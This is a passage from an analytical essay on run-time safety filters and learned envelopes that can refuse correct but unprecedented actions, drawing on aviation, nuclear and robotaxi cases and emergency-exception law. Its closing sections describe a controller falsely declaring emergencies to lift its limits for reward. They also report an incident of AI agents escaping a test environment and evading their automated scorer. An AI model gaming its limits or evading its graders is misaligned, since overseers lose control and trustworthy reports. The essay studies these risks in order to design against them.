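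An envelope that scored actions alone would have allowed Dodge to light the fire, because firefighters often light fires. If it also took the situation into account, it would have had no example of a firefighter setting fire to the grass ahead of his own retreating crew, and its fallback would have been to keep running, as the others did. They had to decide within seconds, and Dodge had no time to explain.

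People on the Great Plains had used escape fires in grass for generations, and James Fenimore Cooper described one in his 1827 novel *The Prairie*. Dodge said afterward that he had never heard of the method. Smokejumpers mostly fought fires in timber, where the ground stays too hot for too long for anyone to shelter on it. His response was new to smokejumpers, so an envelope learned only from them would have missed a solution that was already well known on the kind of terrain they were crossing.

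The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Only one man sheltered in the burned patch, so nobody knows how well it would have protected 16, although the Forest Service's inquiry concluded that the whole crew would have lived if they had followed Dodge. The father of one of the dead argued that Dodge's fire had itself trapped some of the men, but the inquiry did not accept this. Two of the 15 men who ran also survived.

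### Three Mile Island and the danger of familiar responses

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, the familiar response caused the damage. On March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed while the reactor's cooling water was escaping through it.

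Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes and began to replace the water. But the operators were watching the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water to keep the pressure steady. Its water level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into it. They had been trained never to let this tank fill completely, since without the steam cushion a surge in pressure could damage the pipes. Within about three minutes, they shut down one emergency pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted.

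Three Mile Island resembles the imaginary plant with the new leak, where operators throttle the flow out of habit when they should flood the system. But the designers of Three Mile Island had foreseen the need for water, and the automatic system began the right response. Leaving the pumps running while the pressurizer filled had no precedent.

Competent operators had always kept the pressurizer from filling, so an envelope learned from their records would probably have treated a full one as forbidden or at least unfamiliar. It would probably have allowed the operators in the emergency to cut the flow, and if it had controlled the pumps, it might have cut the flow itself. Inverse constraint learning would have inferred the ban correctly, because past operators were avoiding a real danger, but the ban was appropriate only while the reactor had enough water.

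After the accident, regulators told operators to keep the emergency pumps running until certain conditions were met, including the water being at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point. That limit is based on the core's cooling needs, so it allows the pressurizer to fill even if no operator has ever let that happen.

Three Mile Island also had a precedent, and it would have misled a program that learned from outcomes. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators cut the emergency flow for the same reason, then noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. Because the reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, it suffered no damage, and a log of outcomes would have listed cutting the flow with a valve stuck open as harmless. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the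 company to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

Automatic systems can make similar mistakes. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005), a NASA study, describes an airliner whose engines took in ice during takeoff from Sweden in 1991. When the engines began to surge, an automatic feature raised their power, which made the surging worse and helped destroy both. Neither the pilots nor the airline knew the feature existed. In 1996, a blocked sensor gave the autopilot of a Boeing 757 a false airspeed. The autopilot raised the nose by 18 degrees while the automatic throttle cut the power, and the airplane crashed soon afterward.

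Familiar, approved written procedures can fail in the same way when they are used in situations their writers didn't anticipate. A review of pilots' reports in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian and Barshi, 2003) describes a crew that lost hydraulics while taxiing and used a checklist written for flight. The airplane ran off the end of the taxiway. Another report concerns a checklist for cockpit smoke that requires pilots to switch off two fans. This is harmless in the air, but on the ground one of those fans is the main source of cooling for the equipment.

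### Improvisations that failed

People retell the story of Flight 232 and others like it partly because so many people survived. Suppose that people improvise in 1,000 emergencies and it works in 100 of them. If books and training courses describe half of the successes and 2 percent of the failures, they will contain 50 successes and 18 failures. Improvising will then seem to work about 74 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent.

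The failure on Alaska Airlines Flight 261 deserves as much attention as Flight 232. In January 2000, the horizontal stabilizer, the surface that sets the airplane's pitch, jammed on a flight from Mexico to San Francisco. The crew could still control the airplane, but they kept trying to free the stabilizer with its electric motors. It came loose and sent the airplane into a dive. They recovered, but about ten minutes later the worn mechanism failed completely, and all 88 people aboard died. The investigators warned that pilots without clear guidance may improvise repairs that make the condition of a controllable airplane worse. A filter that blocked further use of the motors and displayed an instruction to land might have saved everyone aboard.

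Official investigations have a different bias from popular stories. Governments investigate nearly every fatal airliner crash, so investigators usually record improvisations that kill people. They may miss improvisations that solved a small problem or were unnecessary but harmless, and they learn of a good idea that a crew considered and rejected only if someone mentions it.

Even complete records would contain very few comparable cases. Three crews in the table lost all their hydraulics and used engine thrust to control their airplanes, and in two of these cases most of the people aboard survived. If these were three independent trials with the same chance of success, the true success rate could be anywhere from 9 to 99 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But the airplanes had different damage, and the later crews could learn from the earlier ones.

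Similar failures can also end differently. In Burcham and colleagues' list, two B-52 bombers lost the same tail controls to hydraulic leaks and kept the same other controls. One case is listed among the accidents and the other among the milder incidents.

In the successful cases, McMahan, Haynes and Dodge each acted after the ordinary response had plainly failed, and each relied on a physical effect that would work whether or not anyone had used it before. The crew of the Japanese 747 also acted after their controls had stopped responding, and they relied on the same effect as Haynes, but their plane crashed. These two conditions may be a sensible test for which untried actions to allow, but we can't tell from these cases how often such actions succeed.

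The cases show that the right response can be nearly absent from the record, and that a response with a good record can be disastrous. A learned envelope can therefore refuse good actions as well as bad ones. The cases can't be used to estimate how many bad actions it would refuse for each good one.

### Emergencies with and without a good checklist

The best systematic data come from the NASA study. Burian and colleagues used reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US program that collects voluntary accounts of safety incidents. According to an earlier paper by Burian and Barshi, they searched reports from January 1999 to July 2000 for emergencies and abnormal procedures, found slightly more than 250, and kept the 107 that were relevant. Many of the rest described pilots who had strayed off course.

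The researchers called an emergency "textbook" if it generally involved a single malfunction, crews practiced it heavily in simulators, and a good checklist existed for it. They then judged whether people had handled the emergency well.

| Type of emergency | Handled well | Not handled well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Non-textbook | 6 | 79 | 85 |

Crews handled 86 percent of the textbook emergencies well but only 7 percent of the others. The data come from unverified pilot reports. Burian and colleagues caution that the figures are not representative, because pilots mostly file reports when something has gone wrong.

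This bias could greatly distort the percentages without creating the gap between the two types of emergency. Suppose pilots are ten times as likely to report an emergency that went badly as one that went well, whatever its type. Pilots would then actually have handled about 98 percent of textbook emergencies well, and 43 percent of the others. Non-textbook emergencies would also make up only 42 percent of the total, compared with 79 percent of the reports. But the odds of a good result would still be about 83 times as high in textbook emergencies. Reporting could explain the gap only if the bias differed between the two types. For instance, pilots might enjoy reporting that their training had worked but see no reason to report a successful improvisation.

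The definitions probably account for part of the gap. An emergency counted as badly handled if there was a problem with either the crew's response or the checklists and other materials they had to use. A textbook emergency has a good checklist by definition, so its materials could hardly be the problem, while a non-textbook emergency could count as badly handled because of poor materials even if the crew did everything right.

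The study also doesn't count unprecedented actions. A new emergency may call only for familiar steps, as happened in 1988 when an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. The crew estimated that they completed all or much of 17 checklists, largely from memory, in the 13 minutes before they landed. They had time to look at the written checklists only twice. An envelope that checked each action separately might have allowed nearly everything they did, while one that checked whole sequences might have rejected the combination.

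The 79 badly handled cases also don't show whether crews should have improvised more or less. Some pilots in the sample skipped checklist items on purpose or tried other remedies before looking at the checklist. Others followed the correct checklist and got a bad result. One pilot whose landing gear would not extend went through the same procedure six times in a row. The published counts don't separate these cases or show what would have happened if the crews had acted differently.

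The study by Burian and colleagues raises a problem for training an envelope on simulator sessions. They report that crews in training rarely, if ever, face an emergency that has no checklist. When crews follow a checklist in the simulator, it normally works, so the warning light goes out and the fire stops. Some simulators can't keep a light on after the crew has completed the right steps. Approved responses would succeed in almost all the sessions used to train the program, so the data would contain little evidence that one could fail.

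To better estimate how often unprecedented actions are right, researchers would need to test the actions that crews did not take. They could recreate a sample of non-textbook emergencies in a simulator and pause each one at the moment of decision. They could then run it forward several times with the standard response, with the crew's response, and with other responses that experienced pilots proposed. They would have to choose the sample without regard to how the real emergencies ended. The NTSB's simulator trials did part of this for Flight 232, but they covered only that accident, and the NTSB ran them because of how it ended.

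## What happens after a refusal

The harm of a false rejection is the difference between what the refused action would have achieved and what happened instead. In the plant's new leak, flooding is worth 0.9. Refusing it loses 0.8 if the envelope throttles instead, 0.7 if it holds the flow, and almost nothing if the refusal alerts a technician who floods the plant by hand in time. The fallback can therefore make frequent false rejections fairly harmless or rare ones disastrous, depending on how good it is.

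### The assumption that the fallback works

Most run-time filters guarantee safety only if the system starts in S, the set of states that the fallback can keep safe. The filter allows an action only if the next state is sure to be in S, and otherwise applies the fallback, so a system that starts in S stays there.

This argument can fail in an emergency before the system does anything wrong. Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second toward an obstacle 50 meters away, and its fallback is to brake in a straight line at 5 meters per second squared. It needs 40 meters to stop, so it is in S. Then the road turns to ice, which cuts the braking to 2 meters per second squared. The car now needs 100 meters to stop, so it is outside S.

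If the filter has no information about the ice, it lets the car drive on until the obstacle is 40 meters away, then brakes, and the car hits the obstacle at about 15 meters per second. If it does have that information, it brakes at once, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 meters per second. It would also stop the planner from steering onto an empty verge, because braking in a straight line after the first tenth of a second of steering would still end in a collision, so the next state is not in S. The filter was built to keep the car inside S and cannot choose the least bad action outside it.

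The argument also fails if the state that engineers call safe is dangerous. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to "a halt in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) observes that such requirements rarely specify what a safe state is. Even pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders.

### A robotaxi that should have stayed still

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from reports that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

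Cruise had designed this maneuver to reduce risk. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software either pulled the car out of traffic after a collision or kept it where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. Cruise later reported that a mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane.

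The car stopped early because the software detected that a wheel was slipping. Otherwise, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. Engineers call the goal of such a maneuver a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. He suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. The company recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that the car would have remained stationary with the update.

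Cruise's engineers designed this fallback, and the published accounts don't show that the software learned it from human drivers. A learned fallback might have done no better. The investigators thought an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. But the software had classified the crash as a side impact, and human drivers often pull over after a side impact, so copying them would have led to the same maneuver.

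### Robotaxis that should have kept moving

On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for the answer before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

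Waymo (2026) told its regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55.

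The delays affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The event that stranded the cars also overloaded the Waymo hotline meant to get them moved. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of their time on the phone on hold, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

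An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars share a remote staff that can answer 40 requests a minute. Normally, each car asks once in 100 minutes of driving, which makes eight requests a minute, and answers come at once. In a blackout, each car asks once in ten minutes of driving, which makes 80 requests a minute. The queue grows until each car waits about ten minutes for every ten it drives. Half the cars are then stopped at any moment, so the fleet makes only 40 requests a minute and the queue stops growing.

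Waiting may be a safe fallback for one car but not for hundreds at once. The proof for a single car doesn't cover the larger case because it treats the remote staff and surrounding traffic as fixed. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stranded cars were blocking other robotaxis, and that this gridlock may be hard to clear if the software treats each car as independent. He has also argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard that pausing in a live traffic lane would not meet.

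Waymo's engineers designed this fallback too, and the company's accounts don't show that the cars learned it from people. The delayed action wasn't new, because drivers and Waymo's own cars had crossed many dark intersections, but the number of cars that needed an answer at the same time was. Cruise's car moved without waiting for help, while Waymo's cars waited for help when most of them could probably have gone ahead. A rule to stop and wait would have prevented the dragging in 2023 but made the congestion in 2025 worse, so neither stopping nor moving is a safe fallback everywhere.

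### Asking a person

If no fallback is always safe, an envelope needs a way to allow justified exceptions, most obviously by asking a person. Asking would probably have helped the pedestrian in the 2023 Cruise crash. Remote workers connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see that it had hit someone, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision, a brief wait for remote help is worth the disruption to traffic.

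Asking a person helps less when the situation deteriorates quickly. Suppose flooding the plant is worth 0.9 at first but loses 0.05 for every minute of delay, throttling is worth 0.1, and the person has an even chance of recognizing that flooding is right. If the answer takes four minutes, asking is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4 on average, four times as much as throttling without asking. If it takes 16 minutes, flooding is worth no more than throttling, so asking gains nothing.

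A person reviewing a refusal may have much less than a one-in-two chance of recognizing that an unprecedented action is correct, because their experience resembles the record from which the envelope learned. United's maintenance experts had nothing useful to suggest to the crew of Flight 232, and the other smokejumpers at Mann Gulch ran past Dodge's escape fire. A reviewer who sees only the proposed action, such as "flood the system", is likely to react the same way. Showing the evidence that the usual response is failing and the predicted result of each option would help, although reading them takes time.

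Remote help also depends on equipment that the emergency may disable. Smith speculates that if the power failure had cut all wireless communication, Waymo's cars could not have received help. Remote help requires enough staff, too. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo declined at the same hearing to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. The cautious imitator, which asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree, would also need spare capacity, because a new kind of emergency could make every copy ask at once.

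A system that asks for help too often wears out its helpers in ordinary times too. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that it would be better to reconfigure or replace a system if people routinely have to intervene. He also warns that people may trust a system more than it deserves. Someone who has confirmed a thousand safe crossings may well confirm the next one without checking it.

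To reduce requests for help, Waymo can now notify its fleet of a regional outage so that cars need not contact remote staff at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company also set up internal alerts for sudden jumps in such requests. California has since adopted rules that require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. These changes should make the next blackout go better, but they help less in an emergency that no one has thought to define for the fleet.

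### Predicting the consequences

The controller could instead simulate both the proposed action and the fallback from the current state, and allow the action if its predicted outcome is clearly better. This test doesn't depend on how often anyone has taken the action, so it could approve flooding a plant or steering an airplane by its engines the first time anyone tried it. It is also fast enough for many emergencies in which no person could answer in time.

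But a simulator's predictions are least reliable in the conditions where an exception is most likely to be needed. Suppose its predictions for flooding and throttling each have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors average zero, the simulator ranks the two responses wrongly only about 3 percent of the time in the new leak, because their true values are so far apart. But if engineers fitted it to the old leaks, it would predict about 0.8 for throttling, matching the log. It would then rank the responses wrongly about 41 percent of the time, even if its predictions for flooding were right on average.

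The simulator also has to start from the right state. After the collision in San Francisco, Cruise's software did not register that a person was under the car, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Even a perfect simulation of the pullover would have shown the car moving safely out of traffic if it had started from that mistaken state.

The error can begin even earlier. Koopman notes that, almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and the other car were consistent with a collision. The software did not consider that possibility or predict what would happen if they collided.

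Cao and Bansal's filter compares recent predictions with what followed, which can expose errors about throttling but not about flooding, because the controller hasn't tried flooding. The controller can sometimes try a small, reversible version of an action first. For example, it might open the flooding valve slightly and check whether the pressure responds as predicted. Similarly, the crew of the DHL plane over Baghdad spent about ten minutes learning how their airplane responded to thrust. A small trial wouldn't work for an action that helps only once it is complete, or when the first small step does most of the damage.

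### Emergency authority in aviation and nuclear power

Lawmakers faced a similar problem long before learned envelopes existed. A written rule covers the situations its authors foresaw, and following it in other situations can be dangerous. US law therefore lets pilots and nuclear operators break certain rules in an emergency.

| | Pilots: 14 CFR 91.3 | Nuclear operators: 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) |
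|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An in-flight emergency that requires immediate action | An emergency in which the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety |
| Necessity | The pilot may depart from the rules only as far as the emergency requires | No permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent |
| Approval | The pilot in command decides | At least a licensed senior operator must approve beforehand |
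| Report | In writing, if the Federal Aviation Administration asks for one | By telephone, before acting if there is time and otherwise as soon as possible (as proposed in 1982) |

The pilots' provision covers the general flight rules in the same part of the regulations. The nuclear provision covers a plant's license conditions and its technical specifications, which limit how operators may run it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* applies nearly the same test to plants licensed under a separate set of rules.

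The nuclear provision grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island. Before the provision, regulations allowed no departures from a license. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) proposed the change, it gave the example of operators in the accident who needed to isolate certain tanks of emergency water, so that nitrogen from the tanks would not enter the core while the cooling system was still under substantial pressure. The technical specifications, which were written by people rather than learned from past behavior, prohibited this correct action because no one had foreseen the need for it during licensing.

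The commission expected that crews would also need to depart from procedures in other kinds of emergency. Several failures at once could make two procedures conflict, or an accident could unfold differently from the one a procedure was written for. A routine equipment test might fall due during an emergency and distract the crew.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose not to require a plant's operators to get its staff's agreement before a departure. It reasoned that such a requirement would shift responsibility for safety away from the operators, possibly to on-site officials who were unqualified to judge the action. Instead, it would review each departure afterward and punish the operators only if they had acted unreasonably in the circumstances. A remote worker who has to approve a car's next move from hundreds of miles away is in much the same position as those officials.

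One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wanted a senior operator to make the decision because he understood that ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the technical specifications. The final rule of 1983 requires approval from at least a senior operator. But in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft issued for comment, the agency's staff explained that a more senior manager could decide without holding an operator's license or getting a licensed operator's agreement. Because the right to decide follows the chain of command, the person who decides may not be the one who best understands the limit.

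Gilinsky's concern is more serious for a learned envelope, because a limit inferred from a log comes without a reason that a senior operator could check. With a technical specification, the operator can find out why it exists and judge whether the reason still applies.

We also can't learn from these laws how often emergency departures turn out well. Pilots have to report a departure only if asked, so many may go unreported. The nuclear rule should produce a fuller record, but that record would include only departures, not emergencies in which someone obeyed a limit when they should have departed from it.

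### What an exception for software would have to specify

The laws leave a lot to judgment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission admitted that its proposal gave operators little guidance on which situations would justify a departure. Trained people can apply a phrase like "immediately apparent", but engineers would have to turn it into measurements, thresholds and time limits.

The first step would be to decide which limits the system may set aside. A limit that exists only because an action is missing from the record is a good candidate, since operators may simply never have needed that action. Limits derived from physics, such as the pressure at which a tank bursts, should stay in force, as should limits that protect people outside the system. For example, an exception could let the plant's controller flood the system but still forbid it to vent toxic gas.

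The trigger should be evidence that the fallback is failing, because unfamiliarity alone doesn't justify a departure. In the plant, this could be pressure that keeps rising after several minutes of throttling. Under the necessity test, the controller would then have to check the permitted responses, including holding the flow, and predict that none would be adequate. Engineers would have to limit the time for this search, because a long one could use up the time available to respond to the emergency.

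The proposed action must also pass the allow-or-refuse rule, using current estimates of the fallback's value and the worst the action could do. It should also require a person's approval if someone can answer in time. Otherwise, a separate program could check the prediction, preferably with a model built from different data so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

Finally, the exception has to end. Herrmann describes interventions that change a threshold for a limited time, after which the automated process returns to its usual settings. An emergency exception could expire in the same way unless the evidence for it persisted. Current law gives little guidance on this. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping. None of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

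### Emergencies declared for convenience

A system that can suspend its own limits has a reason to do so whenever they reduce its reward. A plant controller rewarded for output might learn that declaring an emergency lets it run the pumps faster. People face similar temptations, but a pilot can die in a crash and a nuclear operator can lose a license. Software has nothing comparable to lose, so punishing it after the fact is unlikely to deter it unless its training has already penalized false declarations.

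One remedy is to give the controller no reward for output while an exception is in force and score it only on bringing the plant back to a safe condition. Declaring an emergency would then never increase its reward for production. Engineers could also subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each declaration. If an exception is worth 0.8 in a real emergency and 0.05 when it is merely convenient, a penalty of 0.2 discourages only the second. But a controller that overestimates the benefit of an action will declare an emergency and take it despite the penalty.

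The component that declares an emergency should therefore be separate from the controller that benefits from the declaration, and should use sensors the controller can't alter. Perez cites as a warning a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. Separation isn't enough if the controller can cause real emergencies, for example by letting the pressure rise until it reaches the trigger. Reviewers would need a log of the hours before each declaration, and training should give no credit for resolving an emergency the controller caused.

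Honest errors could be a bigger problem than deliberate abuse, because real emergencies are so rare. If a detector checks the plant every minute and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, it raises about five false alarms a year. If a real emergency happens once in ten years, there are about 53 false alarms for each real emergency. Suppose each false alarm leads to a needless flooding that loses 0.2, as it would in an old leak, while flooding in the real emergency gains 0.8. The total loss is about 10.5 for a gain of 0.8. To make flooding worthwhile overall, a second check would have to reject more than 92 percent of the false alarms without rejecting the real emergency.

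The second check could be a person, a simulation or a small trial of the action, and its errors matter less if they are independent of the detector's. A stuck pressure sensor could mislead both the detector and a simulator that uses its readings, but a technician on site might see that nothing was wrong. If the new leak were real, the same technician could confirm that throttling had failed. If no one were close enough to look, the controller would have to rely on other sensors, and an exception strict enough to prevent needless flooding might also prevent flooding needed to save the plant.
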